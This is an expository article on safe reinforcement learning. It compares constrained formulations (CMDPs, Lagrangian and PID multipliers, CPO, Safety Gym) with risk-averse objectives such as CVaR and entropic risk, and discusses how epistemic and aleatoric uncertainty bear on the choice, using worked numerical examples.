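# Constraints or risk aversion in safe reinforcement learning, and how epistemic uncertainty changes the choice

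## What safe reinforcement learning asks for, and two kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning also tries to keep the program from doing damage. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where it matters to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints" during learning, use or both. This definition leaves open how to do so, and researchers still disagree about whether to cap harm, make the program averse to it, or start from the gaps in what the program has learned.

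### A car that learns to drive

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) let a reinforcement learning program drive a real car, a two-seat electric Renault Twizy, on 250 metres of private road. The program is the *agent*. At each step it receives a *state*, which was the image from one roof camera plus the car's speed and steering angle, and picks an *action*, which was a new steering angle and a target speed. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*. After each action, the agent receives a *reward*, a single number, which in this experiment was the car's forward speed. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish, and in this experiment it ended when the human safety driver took over or the car went above 10 km/h.

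The agent tries to maximise the *return*, which adds up the rewards of an episode and gives later ones less weight:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Kendall and colleagues set it to 0.9, so a reward ten steps ahead counts about a third as much as an immediate one. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next form a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of such a problem. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

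Since most of the return lies in the future, the agent also learns a *critic*, a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow a given action in a given state. Training moves the critic's estimate for the present step towards the reward just received plus γ times its estimate for the next step. When the safety driver ends the episode, there is no next step, so the second term is dropped. This is the only way a near-accident affects what the car learns. The agent loses the reward for the distance it would otherwise have covered, but the reward does not reflect whether the car was drifting onto grass or heading for a wall.

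The best version could drive the whole route after 11 training episodes, which took about 15 minutes. That was a first in 2018, and learned driving is still not routine. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) reports rapid progress in simulators but still limited deployment of simulator-trained policies on real roads. It notes that many studies test only in the CARLA driving simulator.

### Three demands that share a name

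People use the word "safety" for an agent's behaviour during training, the behaviour of its finished policy, and its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another. Over those 11 training episodes, the Twizy covered 195.5 metres in total, an average of less than 18 metres an episode, with a person ready to take the wheel and put the car back on the road each time. The finished policy then drove the route without a single intervention. The experiment doesn't show what it would have done in snow.

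Keeping accidents rare *during training* matters when an agent learns in the physical world. A simulated car can crash ten thousand times without damage, but Stachowicz and Levine (2024), in *RACER*, trained a tenth-scale rally car off-road, where a rollover can break the vehicle and a person has to come and reset it. They point out that many existing methods consider safety only at the end of training. An agent that explores at random has to enter a bad state to learn that it is bad. García and Fernández conclude that in high-risk environments no agent can avoid every bad state without some outside knowledge, such as advice from a teacher.

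Most of the well-known algorithms aim for few accidents *by the finished policy*, often without a guarantee. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) tabulates representative methods and marks which have a proof of safety, and for which period. For a limit on expected total cost, one of the most popular forms of constraint, it lists 18 algorithms that learn from their own interaction with the environment. Twelve have no safety guarantee, five have one that applies only after the policy has converged, and one has a guarantee that also covers training. For constraints that must hold with certainty at every step against a fixed threshold, seven of the eight listed methods guarantee safety during training. An algorithm said to "satisfy its constraint" may therefore do so only after training.

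Safe reinforcement learning also asks for sensible behaviour in situations the agent never met in training, which researchers call out-of-distribution situations. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) imagine a self-driving car that reaches a snow-covered road for the first time. Snow makes the tyres more likely to slip and changes how the road looks, so the camera image stops resembling the training data just when the usual way of driving becomes dangerous. A sensible driver slows down, but the researchers observed that the learning algorithms of the time developed no such intuition. Even a perfect safety record in training gives little assurance here, because the road conditions were different.

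### Chance and ignorance

Someone about to throw a die can be unsure in two ways, as Mohammedalamen and colleagues also note. She does not know which number will come up, and she may not know whether the die is loaded. The first is *aleatoric uncertainty* (from *alea*, Latin for die), which comes from chance in the world and remains however much data she has. The second is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from her own ignorance and can be reduced with relevant data.

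A *posterior distribution* quantifies this ignorance by giving each possible explanation a probability, given the data so far. Suppose the die is either fair or loaded so that half of all throws are sixes, and she begins by thinking these equally likely. Her probability for a six on the next throw is then 1/3, halfway between 1/6 and 1/2. She throws the die 12 times and sees two sixes. A fair die is about 18 times as likely as the loaded one to produce that result, so her probability that the die is fair rises from 50% to about 95%. A few dozen more throws would leave her almost certain which die she has, but if it is fair, they would not help her predict the next throw.

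*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) applies the distinction to Markov decision processes. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the transition probabilities or the reward function. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the transitions and rewards, which makes two episodes turn out differently even when the agent has a perfect model and follows the same policy. If the car has never driven on gravel, it has epistemic uncertainty about whether gravel is slippery, as well as aleatoric uncertainty about whether a patch of gravel will throw the wheel to the left on a particular pass.

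Exact posteriors are impractical to compute for large neural networks, so researchers approximate them with an *ensemble*. They train several networks on the same task, each from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different order. The networks end up agreeing where data were plentiful and tend to disagree elsewhere, because the data there don't determine their outputs. Mohammedalamen and colleagues treat each network as roughly one sample from a posterior. Stachowicz and Levine have every network output a whole distribution of returns, so that the spread within one network's output represents chance and the disagreement between networks represents ignorance. Disagreement on unfamiliar input is expected but not guaranteed, because networks with the same architecture and data can make the same mistake.

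The kind of uncertainty an agent faces matters when it can wait, ask a person, or collect missing data instead of betting immediately. These options can help if the agent is uncertain because of ignorance, but more information does not reduce uncertainty due to pure chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, grant that the distinction may not always matter. Bayesians often argue that an agent that must place one bet now needs only the overall probability, whatever mixture of chance and ignorance lies behind it.

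Stachowicz and Levine argue that the two kinds of uncertainty also matter at different times. In their view, ignorance contributes more to catastrophic failures during training, when the robot does not yet know which manoeuvres end in a rollover, and chance dominates once the policy has converged and the robot keeps meeting the same states. This seems right as long as the states stay the same, but a change such as the first snowfall brings the ignorance back.

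The line between the two kinds of uncertainty can shift. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that an extra input can resolve uncertainty that looked irreducible. For example, skids that are unpredictable from a car's camera alone may become partly predictable once an engineer adds a road-temperature sensor. *Machine Learning* (2025), which compares how physicists and machine learning researchers use the terms, warns that the distinction can be ambiguous and that authors use the terms inconsistently. The distinction is clear enough to work with when the sensors and the task are fixed.

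### Averaging the worst cases

An agent, or the person who evaluates it, can consider more than the average outcome. The usual tool is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which averages only the worst fraction of outcomes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example in which the agent has a *cost function*, a signal separate from the reward that marks unsafe events, and a *budget* of 25 for the total cost per episode. The cost is 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other 10. The mean cost is 10, which is within the budget, although one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. CVaR at 0.1, the average of the ten worst episodes, is 100. A policy with a cost of 10 in every episode would have the same mean but a CVaR of 10.

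For a random episode cost *C*, write $F_C^{-1}(u)$ for the cost that a fraction *u* of episodes do not exceed. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du .$$

CVaR is the average cost of the highest-cost fraction α of episodes. At α = 1 this is the ordinary mean, which is 10 in the example. At α = 0.2, half of the episodes in that fraction have zero cost, and the CVaR is 50. As α shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the single worst outcome, so a smaller α gives more weight to the worst cases. For rewards, where low values are bad, CVaR averages the lowest fraction α of returns, and the agent tries to raise it.

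An older measure, *value at risk*, is the quantile itself. In the example it is the cost that 90% of episodes do not exceed, which is 0, and it would still be 0 if the ten bad episodes cost a million each. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) treats this insensitivity to extreme losses as a drawback in some settings and an advantage in others. CVaR describes extreme losses adequately if the model of those losses is right, but if the model is wrong, CVaR may do worse on new data than value at risk, whose estimates are statistically more stable. This is a serious caveat for a learning agent, because it has the least data on rare accidents.

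Papers also differ on what the level means. Tetteh and Fleming use α for the size of the tail, so the worst 10% is α = 0.1. Rigter does the same, as do Stachowicz and Levine. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) use a formula that divides by 1 − α, so the same tail is α = 0.9, although they write of the worst "α-fraction" of losses. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses the formula with 1 − α. The difference is easy to miss but has a large effect. In the example, someone who takes 0.9 as the size of the tail will average the worst 90 episodes and get about 11 instead of 100. From here on, the level always means the worst fraction, so CVaR at 0.1 averages the worst 10%.

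### What to do about the bad tenth

García and Fernández's 2015 survey sorted the ways of changing an agent's objective into four groups. A *constrained* criterion maximises return subject to limits on other quantities. A *worst-case* criterion selects the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. A *risk-sensitive* criterion trades return against some measure of risk, with a parameter that sets how heavily risk is weighted. The fourth group held the remaining criteria, including value at risk and other measures borrowed from finance. The survey separately covered methods that leave the objective alone and change how the agent explores.

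García and Fernández illustrate the stakes with a small problem from Matthias Heger. Leaving aside a small term common to both, one policy has an expected return of 311 and a worst case of 44, while another always returns 310. An agent that maximises the average return chooses the first policy for one extra point. A worst-case agent chooses the second, which is sensible here, but García and Fernández consider the worst-case rule too restrictive in general, because extremely rare events that may never happen can determine the policy. They also criticise constraints, because the designer has to pick the threshold, which may be too loose or too tight, and because a limit of this kind does not prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

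Today's constrained school defines a separate cost function and caps its expected total, as in the Safety Gym benchmark. The risk-averse school builds risk aversion into the objective, often through distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the full distribution of future reward or cost. The third camp would first ask which kind of uncertainty the agent faces. García and Fernández also drew an early version of this distinction when they divided worst-case methods into those for "inherent uncertainty" and those for "parameter uncertainty", which roughly correspond to chance and ignorance.

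The 90 and 10 episodes show why someone might insist on asking it first. Suppose one car has driven its road thousands of times, and on one trip in ten it meets black ice that its sensors can't detect, at a cost of 100. A second car is on a road it has never seen. It has an ensemble of ten networks, nine of which predict a cost of 0 while the tenth predicts a cost of 100 on every trip. If the ten predictions are pooled, the two cars have the same cost distribution, with a mean of 10 and a CVaR at 0.1 of 100. Both therefore meet a budget of 25 on the mean, and both receive the same CVaR penalty. But the first car would learn almost nothing from another trip, and can reduce its risk only by driving more slowly permanently. The second could drive the road slowly once, or ask someone who knows it, and after that would very probably have no reason to drive slowly.

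## The case for constraints: a separate cost function and a budget

The car on black ice and the car on an unknown road each had a cost function and a budget of 25. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), then at OpenAI, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the field's standard way to state safety requirements, without backing any particular algorithm. They argued that the description of what is unsafe should be separate from the description of the task, and that a constraint is its natural form.

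Part of the argument for constraints comes from engineering. Safety engineers keep a system away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm, and their standards express this as limits on the system's state and behaviour. Limits also suit most safety requirements. Ray and colleagues argue that once a system meets a requirement, going further below the limit no longer makes it meaningfully safer. This is convincing for wear on a gearbox but less so for injuries to people, where hardly anyone would name a limit other than zero.

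Separating cost from reward may also let engineers reuse the cost function across tasks, as Ray and colleagues conjecture. A reward function for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but a cost function that penalizes hitting a person applies whatever the robot is building. Such reuse depends on someone being able to specify what is unsafe, which critics of the approach dispute.

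### A reward to maximise and a budget to keep

The mathematics is older than deep learning. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, treats a controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, which has to optimise one of them while the others stay within limits. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) is a Markov decision process with one or more cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_m$ and a budget $d_i$ for each. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy π, and $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ for its expected total cost of type *i*, which adds up over time just as reward does. The problem is then

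$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \;\text{ for every } i .$$

Suppose a delivery car takes one of two routes on each trip. The main road earns a reward of 30 and has an average cost of 50. The back road earns 20 and has an average cost of 10. With a budget of 25 for the average cost per trip, the car can't always take the main road, and if it always takes the back road, its average cost is 15 below the budget. The best policy randomly chooses the main road on 37.5% of trips, which gives an expected cost of exactly 25 and an expected reward of 23.75.

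An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one often doesn't. *Optimal policies for constrained average-cost Markov decision processes*, a 2011 article in the journal *TOP*, shows that, under mild conditions, some mixture of at most *m* + 1 deterministic policies is optimal when there are *m* constraints on average cost. The car has one constraint and mixes two routes. The budget limits only the average cost over all trips, so the policy satisfies the constraint even though three trips in eight have an expected cost of twice the budget.

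Altman reduces small problems with known transition probabilities to linear programs. The unknowns are the *occupation measures*, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these frequencies, so standard software can find the exact optimum. A robot that uses a neural network as its policy and has no known model of its surroundings needs another method.

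### Turning the budget into a penalty

The usual one is the *Lagrangian method*, which replaces the constraint with an adjustable penalty. With a single cost, define

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where the *multiplier* λ is the price of one unit of cost, measured in reward. Now consider

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L(\pi,\lambda).$$

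If a policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, and the inner minimum drives λ towards infinity and *L* towards minus infinity. If the policy is within budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so λ = 0 minimises *L*, which then equals the plain return. The outer maximum therefore selects the policy with the highest return among those within budget, as the original problem requires.

In practice the training program alternates. It improves the policy for the present λ, measures the cost, and then moves λ:

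$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + K\,(J_c - d)\bigr),$$

where *K* sets the size of the step. Take the delivery car with *K* = 0.004 and λ = 0.20. After the penalty, the main road is worth 30 − 0.20 × 50 = 20 and the back road 20 − 0.20 × 10 = 18, so the car takes the main road. The program measures a cost of 50, which is 25 over budget, and raises λ to 0.20 + 0.004 × 25 = 0.30. At that price the main road is worth 15 and the back road 17. The car switches, its cost drops to 10, λ falls to 0.24, and the main road becomes the better choice again.

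The numbers repeat every eight rounds, with three rounds on the main road and five on the back road. Averaged over the cycle, the cost is exactly 25 and the reward is 23.75, the same as for the best random policy. But the car doesn't follow that policy in any single round. Its cost is always either far over the budget or well under it, and an engineer who stopped training at a random round would have a three-in-eight chance of getting a car that always takes the main road.

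### Why the penalty swings

A further problem is that the cost tends to oscillate around the budget, because a neural network changes its behaviour gradually. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that λ is in effect a running total of how far the cost has exceeded the budget. Control engineers call this *integral control*, and it tends to overshoot. λ grows as long as the cost is above the budget, so it is at its peak when the cost comes down to the budget, and it pushes the cost further down. λ then shrinks while the cost is below the budget, so it is at its lowest when the cost climbs back, and the cost overshoots again. Over training, the cost and λ oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart.

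Their remedy is the standard industrial controller, which adds a *proportional* and a *derivative* term to the integral one (hence PID):

$$\lambda = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P\,(J_c - d) + K_I\, I + K_D \max(0,\, J_c - J_c^{\text{prev}})\bigr).$$

Here *I* is the running total, which cannot fall below zero, and $J_c^{\text{prev}}$ is the cost measured at the previous update. The proportional term shrinks as soon as the violation does, which damps the swings. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before it reaches the budget. If the cost goes from 20 to 24 against a budget of 25, the integral method still lowers its penalty, while the derivative term already adds 4*K<sub>D</sub>*.

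Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or overshoot with the plain method in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried. A larger step size *K<sub>I</sub>* also removed the oscillation, but at the highest settings the penalty jumped between extremes and the robots earned less. Adding the proportional term kept costs near the limit and rewards high over a wide range of step sizes. The improvement may not carry over to all tasks, since *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the PID version and an ordinary Lagrangian method on its own tasks, even after considerable tuning.

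### Constrained Policy Optimization

Another way to stop λ from lagging behind is to compute it from scratch at every update, as Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) do in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. Their algorithm, CPO, first runs the current policy and estimates how small changes to the network would alter reward and cost. It then considers only policies whose action probabilities differ from the current policy's by no more than a small amount δ on average. These policies form a *trust region*, so called because the estimates are reliable only near the current policy. Within it, CPO picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within budget. If no policy in the region meets the budget, CPO ignores reward for that update and takes the step that cuts cost fastest.

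The attraction is a guarantee that applies during training. If CPO could solve each step exactly, the next policy's cost would satisfy

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ε is the largest expected change in future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action in place of the old one. The guarantee is weaker than it looks. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 1,400 times ε. If an unsafe step costs 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so with a budget of 25 the bound rules nothing out once ε passes about 0.05. It describes the worst case, and actual violations can be much smaller. The working algorithm also approximates the exact step, so Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin in most of their tests: the agent paid extra cost when a learned model predicted that it would soon enter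 an unsafe state.

In the experiments, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone, or for collecting apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to its limit through most of training. An algorithm with the ordinary multiplier update usually met the limit by the end of training but strayed from it earlier. With that algorithm, a four-legged robot kept roughly to its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

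### The trouble with a fixed penalty

Ray and colleagues object that a designer can't work out the right weight λ from a safety requirement alone. If that were possible, the designer could fix λ in advance, subtract λ times the cost from the reward, and train an ordinary agent without all this machinery. For the delivery car, the right weight is 0.25, the extra reward of the main road divided by its extra cost. If customers start to pay more and the main road earns 40, the right weight rises to 0.5, although the safety requirement hasn't changed. The weight is easy to calculate with only two routes, but for a robot, the designer would have to know before training what the robot is able to learn.

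A poorly chosen penalty weight can make an agent unsafe or keep it from learning the task. Achiam and colleagues trained a four-legged robot on the circle task with fixed penalties. With a weight of 1, it incurred very high costs in pursuit of reward, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper by Ray and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a taxi that pays a fine for each collision. If fares are high enough, the taxi earns more by driving recklessly. With a constraint, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training program raises the fine until the taxi meets it.

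The other objection is that a weight that produces a safe final policy can still allow unsafe behaviour during training. The running robot, for example, can learn a new skill that suddenly makes unsafe behaviour more rewarding. Ray and colleagues write that constraints, together with exploration that satisfies them, solve both problems. This seems right for the choice of weight, but safety during training depends heavily on how the agent explores, because a Lagrangian method raises its penalty only after the agent has done something unsafe. They acknowledge that a CMDP defines which policies are acceptable but doesn't by itself provide a way to explore within those limits.

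### What a penalty can and cannot replace

A defender of penalties has a good answer, which is that a penalty with the right weight gives the same best value as the constraint. The argument swaps the order of the maximum and the minimum:

$$D^* = \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\; L(\pi,\lambda).$$

This is the *dual problem* of finding the best fixed penalty. Its value is at least $P^*$, the best return within the budget, and the difference is the *duality gap*. For the delivery car, *L* is 30 − 25λ on the main road and 20 + 15λ on the back road. The larger of the two is smallest at λ = 0.25, where both equal 23.75. The best random policy within the budget also has a return of 23.75, so the gap is zero.

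*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that this holds in general if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy is strictly within budget. The result is surprising because the return is not a concave function of the policy, and such problems usually have a gap. The proof uses occupation measures, which are the frequencies with which a policy visits states and takes actions. For any weighted average of two policies' frequencies, some third policy produces it, and therefore produces the same weighted average of their rewards and costs. This makes the best achievable return a concave function of the budget, which is enough to rule out a gap. For neural networks, a small gap can remain, and it shrinks as the network gets better at approximating arbitrary policies.

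So trying every weight finds the same best trade-offs between reward and cost as trying every budget. Paternain and colleagues therefore argue for constraints on practical grounds, because the budget is often much easier to specify than the weight.

However, an agent trained with the right weight can still learn a policy that exceeds the budget. At λ = 0.25, the delivery car's penalized return is 30 − 12.5 = 17.5 on the main road and 20 − 2.5 = 17.5 on the back road, so every mixture of the two has the same value. An agent trained with this fixed penalty could take the main road on every trip, at twice the permitted cost, and still be optimal.

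*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) builds a task around this problem. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. It can stay in a region but has to leave the base at every step. Suppose a designer sets a fixed reward per step for each place. If the regions have lower rewards than the base, the agent shuttles back and forth and spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the regions. If a region has a higher reward than the base, the agent goes to the region with the highest reward and stays there. The right policy is optimal only when all three rewards are equal, and then every other policy is optimal too.

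Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by continuing to update the multipliers as the agent acts after training. The policy receives the current multipliers as an extra input, and the reward for visiting a region increases when the agent has neglected it. They prove that the agent's behaviour then meets every requirement in the long run and comes close to the best possible reward, although no single policy along the way needs to be optimal. The delivery car's eight-round cycle is a small example of this behaviour.

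A stronger argument for constraints is that they can express tasks that a single reward based only on the current state and action usually cannot. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, treat a task as a complete ranking of policies from worst to best. They rank policies that break a constraint by how badly they break it, and policies that satisfy it by their reward. They prove that no single reward of this kind can reproduce the ranking, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy satisfies the constraint.

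They first show that if any such reward worked, a fixed weighting of the original reward and cost would work too. But a fixed weighting can fail. For example, with a budget of 25, a policy with reward 21 and cost 24 should rank above one with reward 20 and cost 10, because both are within budget. This requires a weight on cost below about 0.07. A policy with reward 20 and cost 40 should rank above one with reward 30 and cost 50, because both are over budget and the first is over by less. This requires a weight above 1, so no single weight gives both rankings.

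This doesn't contradict the zero duality gap, which concerns only the value of the best policy. Skalse and Abate grant that if a task is defined by a single desired policy that is deterministic and depends only on the present state, some reward function always makes that policy optimal. They prefer the stricter definition because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so a reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly. This is reasonable for safety, where it matters whether a policy is slightly or badly over budget. But the stricter definition gives constraints no advantage over risk aversion, since Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for common risk-averse objectives.

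The equivalence also depends on the agent facing one definite environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the agent knows a transition probability only to within a range and has to prepare for the worst value in it. The duality gap in this example is nonzero unless the range shrinks to a single value. Building epistemic uncertainty into the problem this way can therefore break the result that lets a penalty replace a constraint.

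### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues built a benchmark called Safety Gym to compare algorithms on tasks that a simulated robot performs in a cluttered space. There are three robots: Point, which slides around on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs and must learn to walk. Each can do three tasks. In Goal it moves to a series of target positions, in Button it presses whichever button is highlighted, and in Push it moves a box to a target. Every combination of robot and task comes in an empty version for debugging and two versions with obstacles, one sparse and one dense. This makes 18 environments with constraints and 9 without.

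The things to avoid differ in how they behave. *Hazards* are circles on the ground that the robot can enter but shouldn't. *Vases* are fragile blocks that move when touched, *pillars* are rigid, and *gremlins* are moving objects that the robot has to dodge. Pressing the wrong *button* is also unsafe. The cost is 1 on any step when the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, so brushing a vase has the same cost as hitting a pillar. The software randomises the layout at the start of each episode so that the robot can't memorise a safe path.

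Ray and colleagues set the budget at 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps, so a robot could be unsafe 2.5% of the time and still satisfy the constraint. They recorded three quantities: the average return per episode, the average cost per episode, and the *cost rate*, which is the average cost per step over all of training. The cost rate therefore includes the unsafe steps an agent takes before it has learned anything. They admit that an agent whose cost is steady can have the same cost rate as one whose cost swings wildly.

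They tested two standard algorithms that ignore cost, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), as well as Lagrangian versions of both, and CPO. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, scaled so that PPO scores 1. Violation is the final policy's average cost in excess of the budget, so a policy that meets the budget scores 0.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
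|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly met the budget but gave up between two thirds and three quarters of the return. CPO kept most of the return, but its excess cost was 59% of PPO's. Ray and colleagues propose ranking any agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that satisfies it, so CPO ranked below the Lagrangian methods. This reversed the 2017 result, although Achiam was an author of both papers. The 2019 paper attributes CPO's worse performance to approximation errors and harder environments. It also left out the learned predictor of unsafe states that had served as CPO's safety margin. This may have put CPO at some disadvantage, though in 2017 CPO had nearly met its limits without the predictor.

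The averages hide large differences between robots. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57% of PPO's return with Point but only 5% with Doggo, and PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing with Doggo. Doggo learned to walk well when it could ignore cost, so the constrained algorithms seem to have failed at learning to walk and avoid obstacles at the same time. A robot that gets nowhere can stay within budget without having learned anything useful about safety. Ray and colleagues used three training runs per environment and tuned the settings by hand, and they warn that none of the scores shows an algorithm at its best.

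Later algorithms improved on these 2019 results. A year later, Stooke and colleagues reported a better trade-off between return and constraint violations on a dense Doggo task. The software that connected the benchmark to its physics simulator received no updates after 2021, and Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt the benchmark to work with the simulator directly. They added a racing car, a four-legged "ant", and new tasks such as running under a speed limit. They also added environments where the agent sees only camera images, and others where several agents act together, each with its own costs and budgets. They released 16 algorithms with the new version and compared them across 54 environments. The underlying problem is still a CMDP with a separate cost function and a budget set by a person.

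### Risk measures on reward and on cost

Ray and colleagues also reject several other definitions of safety, including a risk measure applied to the return. They object that a single reward function mixes how well the agent does its job with how much harm it does. A delivery car may have a low return because it sat in traffic or because it hit a cyclist. An agent that is averse to low returns avoids both, in proportion to how much each lowers the return. To make it avoid hitting cyclists more strongly, a designer has to add a collision penalty to the reward and again guess the right weight.

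This is a strong objection to using risk aversion in place of a cost function, but it doesn't apply to risk aversion about cost. Ray and colleagues themselves note that a CMDP can include other kinds of limit, and they cite work by Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues that constrains the CVaR of total cost or the probability that total cost exceeds some level. The policy from the earlier example, with ten bad episodes in a hundred, meets a budget of 25 on its mean cost but not on its CVaR at 0.1. The designer still describes harm separately and chooses a limit, but applies that limit to a different statistic.

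The change can matter in practice. *Saute RL* compares the two kinds of limit on a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal. The average safety cost during training was 16.65 with an ordinary Lagrangian method and 1.02 with one that used CVaR. The task score fell from 2.91 to 2.72, a small drop compared with the variation between episodes.

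## The case for risk aversion in the objective: planning and learning for bad outcomes

A limit on the CVaR of cost still requires someone to write the cost function. The risk-averse school argues that an agent often doesn't need a separate cost function. Serious harm tends to come in rare episodes, and the average return hides them. An agent that tries to improve its worst returns will avoid whatever causes them, even if nobody listed it as a hazard. In Rigter's medical example, an aggressive treatment may have the best outcome for most patients but seriously harm a few. A program that maximises the average outcome recommends it, while a doctor may accept slightly worse results for the majority to spare those few.

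The argument depends on bad outcomes reducing the reward. A delivery car that crashes loses its cargo and the rest of the day's fares, so a risk-averse car has reason to avoid every kind of crash, including kinds that no engineer foresaw. But if frightening cyclists doesn't reduce its fares, risk aversion gives it no reason to slow down. Rigter also grants that the average is a natural objective when an agent repeats a task so often that good and bad runs cancel out. This is true of fuel consumption but not of fatal crashes, which good runs can't offset.

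A risk measure changes how the agent weighs its possible total rewards without changing the reward function. A designer could instead add large negative rewards for disasters, but Rigter objects that this makes the reward even harder to design and obscures what the algorithm is optimising. Ray and colleagues raise a similar objection to fixed penalties.

### Three measures of one gamble

Take the delivery car again, now with a single reward that includes the loss from a crash. The main road earns 30 on nine trips in ten and loses 30 on the tenth. The back road always earns 20. An agent that maximises the average takes the main road, which earns 24 per trip. A risk-averse agent could instead subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean of the return *R*,

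$$\mathbb{E}[R] - k\,\mathrm{Var}(R),$$

or use *entropic risk*,

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-\beta R}\bigr],$$

where the exponential gives low returns much more influence than high ones. The exponential form goes back to Howard and Matheson (1972), whom *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) credits with the first study of risk-sensitive Markov decision processes. A larger *k* or β makes the agent more cautious. The third common choice is CVaR. The table sets *k* and β to 0.02 and adds a version of the back road on which one customer in ten gives a tip of 60.

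| Route | Mean | Mean minus variance | Entropic risk | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 24 | 17.5 | 19.6 | −30 |
| Back road | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Back road with tips | 26 | 19.5 | 23.6 | 20 |

All three measures rank the back road above the main road. But the agent that subtracts variance prefers to get no tips, because tips raise the variance from 0 to 324 and lower its score. This preference is irrational, since a tip can only help.

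Rigter explains such failures with the axioms of a *coherent* risk measure. An option that is at least as good in every case must not count as riskier. Adding a fixed payment must shift the measure by exactly that amount, and doubling all stakes must double the risk. The risk of two gambles taken together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks. Mean minus variance satisfies only the axiom about fixed payments. Entropic risk doesn't penalize the tips, but it violates the axiom about stakes. If every return were ten times larger, the main road would score about −185 instead of 196, so the right β depends on the unit of reward. Chow and colleagues note that choosing β is often difficult.

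CVaR satisfies all four axioms, and its level is easy to explain to a passenger or a regulator. However, it ignores everything outside the tail, including the tips. Rigter shows that several policies can share the best possible CVaR, and proposes choosing the one with the highest mean.

Ignoring good outcomes also slows learning. At a CVaR level of 0.1, a method that learns only from the worst episodes discards nine in ten. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) lists this inefficiency and "blindness to success" among the known problems of methods that adjust a policy directly to improve its CVaR. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) uses spectral risk measures, a broader family that can average over all outcomes while giving more weight to worse ones.

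### An adversary with a budget

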